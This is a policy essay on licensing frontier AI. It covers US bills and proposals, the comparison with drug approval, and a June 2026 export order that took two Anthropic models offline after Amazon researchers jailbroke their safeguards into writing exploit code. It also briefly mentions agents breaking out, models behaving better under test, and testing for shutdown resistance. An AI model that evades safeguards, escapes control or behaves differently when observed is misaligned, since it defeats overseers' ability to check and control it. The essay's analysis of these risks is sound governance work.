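In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework for AI legislation that included licences for advanced models. Congress never enacted the framework. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) cites it among the calls for licensing and discusses the choices a drafter would face. A Senate bill from the same Congress, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have placed that office in the Commerce Department, but it lapsed in January 2025.

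*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue separate licences for training, computing power and applications.

One such bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is still before Congress. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled it in September 2026, and it is in committee in both chambers as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but the Los Angeles Times reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over both chambers in January, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants her party to start with a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence. The sponsors would have to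 reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and President Trump, whose June order disclaims mandatory licensing, could veto it.

States can write licensing laws too. Bill A3356 in the New York State Legislature would add an article on advanced AI systems to state law, with licence fees, an advisory council and a secretary with rule-making powers.

| Proposal | What would need permission | Status in early December 2026 |
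|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Wide release of a frontier model, and possibly its development | History: a 2023 white paper that left the choice open |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Advanced models | History: never enacted |
| ControlAI | Training above 10^25 FLOP; running a data centre above 10^17 FLOP/s; building applications on a licensed model | A campaign group's outline |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing or distributing systems trained with 10^25 operations or more; separate approval before deployment | Live, but lapses in January 2027 unless reintroduced |
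| New York bill A3356 | Advanced AI systems | Introduced in the 2025–2026 session |

### Choosing the activity and the trigger

Licensing a model's release resembles approving a medicine, since the developer has a finished product to show. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that this is enough for models able to cause large-scale harm. A model can be stolen or used internally before release, which is a problem for any rule that begins at release, and some developers may never intend to release their model. For example, a model that designs products for its owner could have large effects without any outside users.

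Supporters of development licences point to two cases in which American law requires permission during research. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, check who has access and let inspectors in. Both activities can hurt people before there is anything to sell, and the main argument for licensing the training of a model is that it can too.

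Smith uses Microsoft and OpenAI to illustrate how each stage of a model's development and release could be licensed. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. A single licence could also cover all three stages, with conditions for each. Separate licences give the authority more chances to stop a project, but they require more applications and more waiting.

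ControlAI would license the data centre from 10^17 FLOP/s, which is roughly the rated 16-bit speed of 100 Nvidia H100 chips. Running flat out, a cluster of that size would reach the threshold for a training licence after:

10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds ≈ 3.2 years

The regulator would therefore know about a cluster long before its owner could use it to train a covered model in a reasonable time. Licensed operators would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. The drawback is that 100 such chips cost only about $3 million in 2025, so the rule would apply to many organisations that have no plans to build frontier models.

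The training threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or about $7 million of computing at the price Heim and Koessler assumed, is low for a licence, but it still misses some strong models, such as Kimi K2.5. ControlAI partly addresses this by adding general intelligence benchmarks to its compute thresholds and by forbidding certain abilities in models of any size. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have its new secretary adjust the threshold every year. The Act also counts integer operations, according to The Standard, so developers could not avoid the threshold by training in an integer format.

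Building on an existing model produces the most applications. ControlAI's proposal would require a licence for applications that use a licensed model but approve them automatically if they add no significant capability. But someone has to decide whether an added capability is significant, and developers often find out what a modification can do only after making it. The rules could let developers certify that they have added no significant capability, with spot checks by the regulator and penalties for false statements.

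### Evidence and the standard for approval

An applicant for a training licence has no model to test yet, so it can submit only plans and evidence about itself, such as how it will protect the weights from theft, what it expects the model to be able to do, and when it would stop. ControlAI would ask for risk plans that match the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable risk. Anderljung and colleagues add registers of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new run.

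Evidence about a model can improve once training begins. Smith would make licences depend on evaluations at regular intervals during training, before release, and continuously afterwards. Developers seeking permission to release a model would also have to show that it behaves safely and that they have fixed the problems testers found.

The standard for approval determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be. Anderljung and colleagues would license a release if the developer complies with published safety standards. ControlAI would forbid any system without a "safety case", a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous abilities. If officials cannot follow the argument for either danger or safety, the developer would still get a licence under a standard it can meet by completing required steps, but not under ControlAI's.

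Weighing a model's benefits against its risks is hard when the probabilities are small. Approval is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is below the benefit of releasing the model divided by the harm the catastrophe would cause. With a benefit of $20 billion and a harm of $20 trillion, the limit is 0.1%. Nobody has a method that could distinguish a model with a 0.01% chance of causing such a disaster from one with a 1% chance.

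Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that an authority that refused a licence whenever someone imagined a world-ending scenario would never approve anything, because anyone can imagine one. A workable statute probably has to set criteria officials can check, such as specified dangerous abilities, a level of security and a set of completed tests, even though these are only rough proxies for the risk itself.

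### Deadlines, conditions and inspection

A deadline for deciding licence applications can protect applicants from official inaction, but how well it does so depends on what happens when the authority misses it. If the licence is then granted automatically, the authority can only block applications, and a company could get a licence by submitting more paperwork than staff can read in time. If the application is refused automatically, the deadline gives the applicant no protection. The law could let the authority extend the deadline once, with written reasons, and then require a decision that a court can review. ControlAI's proposal sets no deadline for training licences.

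Licences usually come with conditions. Smith suggests secure facilities, limits on who can access the weights, programmes to detect disloyal employees, and monitoring of what users ask and what the model answers. Drafters could overlook that requiring monitoring after release also bans open-weight release, because a developer can't monitor copies that other people run. If a legislature wants that ban, it should say so openly. Otherwise, it needs separate conditions for open models.

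Experience with medicines suggests that conditions become weaker once a product is on sale. American drug companies often promise further studies in return for approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 such commitments (31%) and had submitted another 8 for review. An AI model can be obsolete in far less than five years, so an authority would do better to require most of the evidence before approval, and to refuse a company's next licence until it has met the conditions of the last one.

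Banking gives an idea of what close inspection requires. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators see hundreds or even thousands of figures from each institution every quarter, according to Carpenter and Ezell. Frontier AI would need far fewer examiners because it has only a handful of companies. But those companies also report far less than banks do, and regulators would have to build a reporting system before inspectors could make much use of it.

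### Withdrawal and appeal

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, its new department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation and forfeit related assets. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also proposes a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forcing a company to dissolve. Individuals who acted recklessly could face up to 20 years in prison.

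Penalties this severe may deter companies from looking for problems. A developer that could be dissolved for building a system able to resist shutdown has a reason not to test for that ability. The statute could reduce this effect by treating a company leniently if it finds a forbidden ability, stops development and reports the finding within days.

Withdrawing a licence is also harder when many people depend on the model. Hospitals or banks may have built services on it, so switching it off at once would itself cause harm. The authority therefore needs milder steps, such as barring the developer from taking new customers or turning off one dangerous function. None of these works on weights people have already downloaded.

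ControlAI describes a board that can order shutdowns, but no way to appeal its orders. American courts can normally review an agency's decision, but a case may last longer than a model's commercial life, and some of the evidence will be secret. A small appeal panel with technical staff, security clearance and a deadline of a few weeks would work better. The model would stay off until the panel decided, because a catastrophe could not be undone, while a company could be compensated for a wrongful shutdown.

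### The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill

The licensing system in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would first bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems, and from deploying unreleased ones, until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, according to The Standard. The sponsors want to hold companies to their earlier promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to stop or pause if a technology outran its safeguards, a judgment that licensing would give to an outsider.

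The pause as described has no end date, so its length would depend on who appoints and pays the department's staff. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and Congress could do the same by withholding money, whether or not they wanted AI development to stop. Setting up the department first and requiring licences from a fixed date would avoid this, but companies would then rush to train models before that date.

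The ban on modifying models could also prevent companies from repairing them. A company that found a dangerous fault in a model already on sale would normally retrain it. The bill has the department supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which may allow such retraining, but the bill should state this exception explicitly.

The definition of superintelligence has already changed once. The summary by Sanders and Casar included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might have covered models already in use. The House bill defines it as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. An official would still have to decide which fields count and how to compare a model with a person in each.

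### The comparison with drug approval

People who want AI licences often ask for an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. In a January 2022 poll cited by Anderljung and colleagues, 52% of respondents supported this kind of approval for certain AI systems. A later survey found 70% support.

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto. The regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. Companies would have less reason to test thoroughly if the regulator couldn't refuse approval, and the regulator would have little evidence for its decision if it didn't require tests.

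Combining them changes how companies behave well before the regulator makes a decision. The regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the company would want for itself, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products and will soon need the regulator's approval again, so even a rich company has a reason to keep a good reputation. AI companies depend on new models in a similar way, so this part of the comparison seems to hold. Most of the cost comes from the tests rather than the decision, so a shorter deadline for the agency would save less than companies might hope.

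Drug approval also relies on conditions that took decades to develop, and AI meets them unevenly.

A drug is a defined product, and patients take the same molecule the company tested. An AI model changes when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new software tools, and its risks can change too. Regulators must then decide when a modified model counts as a new one, and whether an incident with one version is evidence about another. A drug that fails its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone while it stays in storage, but a thief can copy the weights of an unapproved model.

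**Measurable risk.** Doctors know that many drugs can damage the liver, how to detect the damage and roughly what it leads to. Large trials then show how often it occurs. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, none of which included a large enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also behave better during a test than in use. Some measurements have improved since their paper appeared in 2024. UK AISI can now compare how far different models get through a simulated attack on a company network. That helps officials judge one kind of misuse, but is much less informative about loss of control.

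AI development is harder for outsiders to observe than drug development. A clinical trial involves hospitals, patients and outside scientists, so a company can hardly run one in secret, whereas an AI developer can train and test a model entirely on its own premises. Large training runs leave traces with cloud companies, which is why ControlAI wants those companies to be licensed too. What happens to a model after training is harder to see, sometimes even for its owner. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out in July, and an outside inspector would probably not have noticed sooner.

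Bans on unapproved medicines are enforceable partly because doctors, pharmacies and insurers refuse to handle them. AI has few such gatekeepers, and customers can reach foreign models over the internet. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement one of the two greatest obstacles to drug-style approval for AI, along with the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

They conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, but that governments could create them. The FDA's history supports this. A 1906 law let the American government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not approve them before they were sold. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and companies had to prove that their drugs worked only after 1962. Governments could similarly begin with reports and testing for AI models, and add a veto once they know which results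 matter.

People can learn from mistakes only if they can recover from them, and Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning this way may fail for the most severe risks. The case for an early licence is therefore strongest for someone who expects an irreversible disaster with little warning, while someone who expects a series of smaller accidents first has more reason to start with reporting rules. The breaches of 2026 are more consistent with smaller accidents coming first, but they don't prove that a larger accident will follow that pattern.

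### Protection for incumbents, and capture

The fixed costs of getting a licence weigh more heavily on small companies. If an application cost $5 million in tests, lawyers and security, it would add 0.5% to the spending of a company with a $1 billion annual research budget, but 71% to the cost of a newcomer's $7 million training run. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen established companies and suggest subsidies for smaller ones. A much higher compute threshold would be simpler and would exempt most newcomers, but it would miss dangerous models that need little compute.

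In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that licensing could also lead to regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the companies it regulates. AI companies know far more about their models than officials do, and a regulator that depends on them for explanations may adopt their view of what is reasonable. Anderljung and colleagues share the concern and list some precautions, including a waiting period before officials may work for companies they regulated, staff rotation, independent experts and the involvement of a wide range of interest groups in rule-making. Howard notes that many contributors to their paper had ties to OpenAI and Google, which would benefit from barriers to competition. These ties are a reason to check the paper's arguments carefully, but they do not refute them.

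Neither side measures how much harm regulatory capture does. The history of drug regulation gives a little evidence against the related idea that regulators always compete to be lenient. Carpenter and Ezell report that European countries long had weaker testing rules than the United States but gradually moved towards the American system, and that many observers now consider Europe stricter. One industry's experience can't settle the matter for AI, where a company can move its work abroad more easily than a drug maker, whose patients stay where they are.

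Expertise is scarce because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Smith suggests that a licensing body could be part of the Commerce Department, which has experience testing AI and controlling chip exports, or the Energy Department, which has national laboratories, supercomputers and staff who handle nuclear secrets. Either could start sooner than a new department. Any licensing body would need its own technical staff and computing power to do more than read the results applicants submit.

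### Delay and foreign competition

AI models lose value quickly while they wait. A drug company keeps its patent during a review, but an AI developer may find that competitors have caught up. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then over a review of t months it falls by:

r^(t ÷ 12)

If r is 3, 16 or 60, as estimated for the compute cap, the compute that competitors need to reach the same ability falls by a factor of 1.7, 4 or 7.7 during a six-month review. The review would also use up most of the seven-month lead that Finke thinks American companies have. A 30-day review would use up about one month of it.

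Inspectors can do much of the work before the model is finished. If they test it at several points during training, as Smith proposes, the final decision can come soon after the last test. This requires officials to be inside the company early, and the law must cover what happens if the last version performs very differently from earlier ones.

A national licence does not bind foreign developers, so it does not prevent misuse of models developed abroad. A national ban on open-weight release has the same limit. Carpenter and Ezell add that laboratories and data centres may move to countries where complying with the rules is cheaper, and they consider international agreement far more important for AI than for medicines. The Sanders–Casar bill would make such agreements official American policy and support them with export controls.

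The objection is weaker for loss of control, but only while American companies build the most capable models. While they lead, an American licence covers the developers most likely to encounter a new danger first, and it can require them to contain a model that no foreign company could yet build.

### Concentration of power

Howard worries more about who gets to use the most powerful technology. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on safety would therefore let the public use such models only through restricted services. Employees of the licensed companies would still have the full models and could use them to build better ones, so their advantage would grow. Other companies, governments and criminals would then try to steal the weights or get into positions of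 influence. He says the licensing board itself would become "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

Even without licences, leading companies keep their best models closed for commercial reasons, and outsiders have to use restricted services. Licensing would make this harder to change, but it could also reduce the companies' advantage by giving public inspectors access to models that only employees can see today.

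The risk that a powerful licensing board would be abused for political ends is harder to address. An administration could approve its friends' models quickly and leave its critics' applications unread. The dispute over whether the Trump administration already decides who may use new models shows how quickly such suspicions arise when the rules are secret. The board could limit abuse by publishing its standards, giving written reasons for its decisions and allowing quick appeals, though some of the evidence on biological or cyber weapons would have to stay classified.

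Howard would regulate the uses of AI instead of licensing its development. People who connect AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and pass safety checks, and governments would secure targets such as chemical laboratories. These measures would help whatever else a government does. But he also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful because only its use can do harm. That distinction is much less useful after the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test that a rule on commercial uses would not have covered.

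### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), proposes regulating the company. Its sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would have duties for all its frontier AI work, whatever the size of each model.

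The main reason given for regulating companies by their spending, rather than models by their training compute, is that models change too fast for legal definitions. Soon after the governor vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, OpenAI released o1, which answered difficult questions better by working on them for longer. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Drafters would also have to decide whether compute used in failed training runs and in learning after release counts towards the threshold. Companies and their spending change more slowly, and legislators understand budgets better than training methods.

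A licence that examines each model separately could miss risks that don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival state steal an important training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also create a serious risk by letting a skilled autonomous model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology work with a weaker model that has it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can reasonably approve a drug as a product, because a pill in a patient's cabinet does not become more dangerous if its manufacturer later makes a mistake. They supervise the bank behind a financial product, because the product can become unsafe overnight if the bank fails. An AI service seems closer to a financial product, since its safety depends on filters, monitoring and updates that the company has to maintain. The comparison no longer fits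 once a developer publishes the model's weights, because the company has given up control of the model.

Companies might try to avoid the rule by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already let authorities treat firms under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think evasion would be obvious in an industry where only five to ten American companies work at the frontier.

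The second objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously, is that dangerous models could come from companies below the threshold. At $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $1 billion would pay for about 140 training runs of that size. Companies also spend heavily on staff and experiments, so this comparison exaggerates the gap. Still, a small developer could build on published methods or distil a stronger model and stay far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread this widely. They expect that society would have to invest heavily in its defences and that the leading companies would still need special rules.

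A government that regulates AI companies rather than individual models must still decide how strict the rules should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of options, from disclosure duties to the permanent oversight and site licences used for nuclear power, without endorsing any of them. A government could therefore license AI companies, as it does banks, or only require them to publish reports. The draft Great American AI Act combines regulation of companies with regulation of models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, the draft defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" separately and provides for independent organisations to verify compliance.

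A licensing law could also combine the two approaches. A company licence would cover security, internal use, staff and incident reports, which continue whether or not a new model is due. The company would need separate approval only before a step likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious new risk, such as a much larger training run or the release of weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a similar test for extra disclosures, so that nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The company would first judge which steps qualify, and inspectors would need enough access to challenge that judgement. A second trigger, based on abilities that testers had found in a developer's models, could still bring smaller developers under the law.

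## The export licence imposed on two Anthropic models in June 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models. This is the closest the United States has come to licensing a frontier model.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*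 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

Before the launch, US government testers, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

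Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round some of the safeguards, and their report reached the government. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to one of them cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

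Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a licence before transferring either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

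### From partial permission to withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June and talked to them almost daily. Meanwhile more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The order still applied to Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first, which makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than the classifiers protecting a public product.

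Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside computing power for government tests.

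Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company also says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that these were "extraordinarily strong".

Official statements support part of this. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, told a House committee in July that CAISI assesses frontier models for the department (S&P Global, 2026). So the government very probably tested the safeguards before it withdrew the order. But CAISI does not appear to have published its results, and the favourable verdict comes only from Anthropic.

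### The government's reason and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's letter gave a legal reason, the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but no facts to support it. David Sacks gave a fuller explanation on X the next day, writing that the administration had acted reluctantly after Anthropic refused to deal with the jailbreak, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' claims, and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds an unnamed official's complaint.

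| Point in dispute | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the jailbreak was | It gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |
| Whether Anthropic had a chance to act | Officials asked it to fix the fault or withdraw Fable 5, and Dario Amodei refused | Officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and did not describe the threat |
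| Whether it took the warning seriously | Not seriously enough; deeper engagement could have avoided the order | Its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports that it gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and that all eight produced the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak added little risk beyond what other models already posed.

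But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a commercial interest in the result. Its tests also cover only what Amazon reported, while officials may have feared that someone could widen the gap. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it remains unclear whether any third party validated Amazon's claims.

Officials may have had another reason. Semafor reported that the government was worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. That concern would fit the letter's language about foreign intelligence services better than a fault in Fable 5 would. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection.

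### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department keeps these letters private and has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers.

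Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses the two legal powers that the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in certain countries will obtain it.

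Lawyers' main doubt was whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

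American law also has a "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule could well cover foreign employees of Anthropic who handle the weights. It is much harder to apply to customers, because BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

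Lutnick's use of the second power was also a problem, because the regulation on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries and he applied it to every foreigner, including citizens of close allies.

The government could reply that giving access to a model amounts to giving away the technology, because foreign laboratories can distil the model. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak because the deemed export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein offers a narrower theory, in which some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers. It would justify blocking the whole model only if the filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did. Rozenshtein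 nonetheless considers the government's authority plausible.

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Congress had never clearly authorised such an order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). BIS can therefore send another company the same kind of letter, and that company will not know whether the letter is lawful.

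### The order judged as a licence

Anthropic had at most a day's notice. An emergency can justify such short notice, because a long warning would give attackers time to use the fault. But officials would still have to explain the fault for the company to be able to fix it. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence when it shut the models down.

A greater defect was that nobody had published a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government could withdraw a model. Anthropic had warned at launch that every model's safeguards would probably fail in some way, so a rule that allowed no jailbreaks would stop all frontier releases. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them.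 The scale seems sensible, but a regulator would have to set the level that triggers an order, because developers have an interest in setting it high.

Without a standard, outsiders also cannot check whether the government treats companies alike. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether he had tested all models against the same standard, what evidence he had and what would persuade him to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

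Internal checks were also weak. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. BIS could therefore impose a worldwide restriction with fewer approvals than it might need to license a single shipment.

The order had no deadline. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but he resolved the matter by exempting some users and then withdrawing the requirement, without publishing criteria for either decision. Legion's lawsuit was the only challenge to reach a court, and a normal case would have taken far longer than 18 days. Anthropic had to rely on negotiation, which works better for a company valued at over $900 billion than for a start-up.

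Rasser proposes a statutory process for such cases. An independent agency would check an urgent claim within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish a written decision within 30 days, and courts could review that decision. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. Under his timetable, the final decision could have come later than the actual withdrawal did. The main benefit would be a milder remedy. He would respond to a narrow jailbreak with a repair and closer monitoring, so Fable 5 might never have gone offline.

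### Speed and power

The order took effect in under five hours and required no new agency or law. It worked because both models were closed and ran on the servers of one American company, which chose to comply.

The government also had power over other AI companies. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing scheme the president ordered on 2 June.

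Security teams immediately lost a tool they were using to find weaknesses, and European governments soon complained about depending on decisions in Washington. After this episode, a company that finds a jailbreak in a partner's model might keep quiet to avoid a shutdown, while a rival might exaggerate one to cause a shutdown. Nobody has shown that the order prevented an attack. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no harm from a jailbreak of Fable 5, but there would also be no harm to report if the order had worked as a precaution.

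The case is only partly relevant to the design of a development licence. Lutnick restricted who could use two finished models, but Anthropic could still train new ones, and its American staff could still use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 internally. The order therefore did almost nothing to reduce the risk of losing control of a model inside the company. Officials also had an easier task than a licensing authority would have, because they had a working model, a specific fault and a repair they could test. None of these exists when a company applies for a training licence.

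## Requiring safety tests before release

The June order forced two Anthropic models offline although nobody had published a standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify this. A testing requirement sets such a standard in advance. Drafters of the law must decide which models it covers, which harms matter, how testers examine each model before its release, and what happens after a bad result.

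| Step | What happens | Main choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the models | The law defines which models need a test | Training compute, company size or measured ability |
| 2. State the harm | The law describes what it aims to prevent | How large the harm must be, and whether loss of control counts |
| 3. Build the tests | Experts turn the harm into tasks for the model | Public or secret tasks |
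| 4. Elicit | Testers try to get the model's best performance | Tools, number of attempts, and use of a version without refusals |
| 5. Test the safeguards | Testers try to get round refusals, filters and monitoring | How skilled the testers are and how long they have |
| 6. Report | Testers write up the results | Who sees them, and how soon |
| 7. Decide | Someone compares the results with a standard | What happens if the model fails |
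| 8. Retest | Testers return after a change or an incident | How large a change must be |

### Choosing the models and the harm

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licences in 2023 and safety tests in September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would cover any system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy, who would run the tests, could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect.

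The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adds two tiers based on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Every developer above the threshold would have to publish a report on each new model. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. An outside verifier would continuously assess only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A start-up with little revenue would therefore avoid continuous assessment, however capable its model was.

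Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), the official in charge could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower them. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, far below the threshold. Allowing changes in both directions would be safer.

Executive Order 14409 covers models based on their measured ability rather than compute. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is covered by comparing its hacking skills with a classified benchmark. This method could cover an efficient model that a compute trigger would miss. However, someone has to test a model to find out whether the order applies to it, and a developer cannot work out the answer alone. The order therefore lets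 developers ask the government about a model they are still building.

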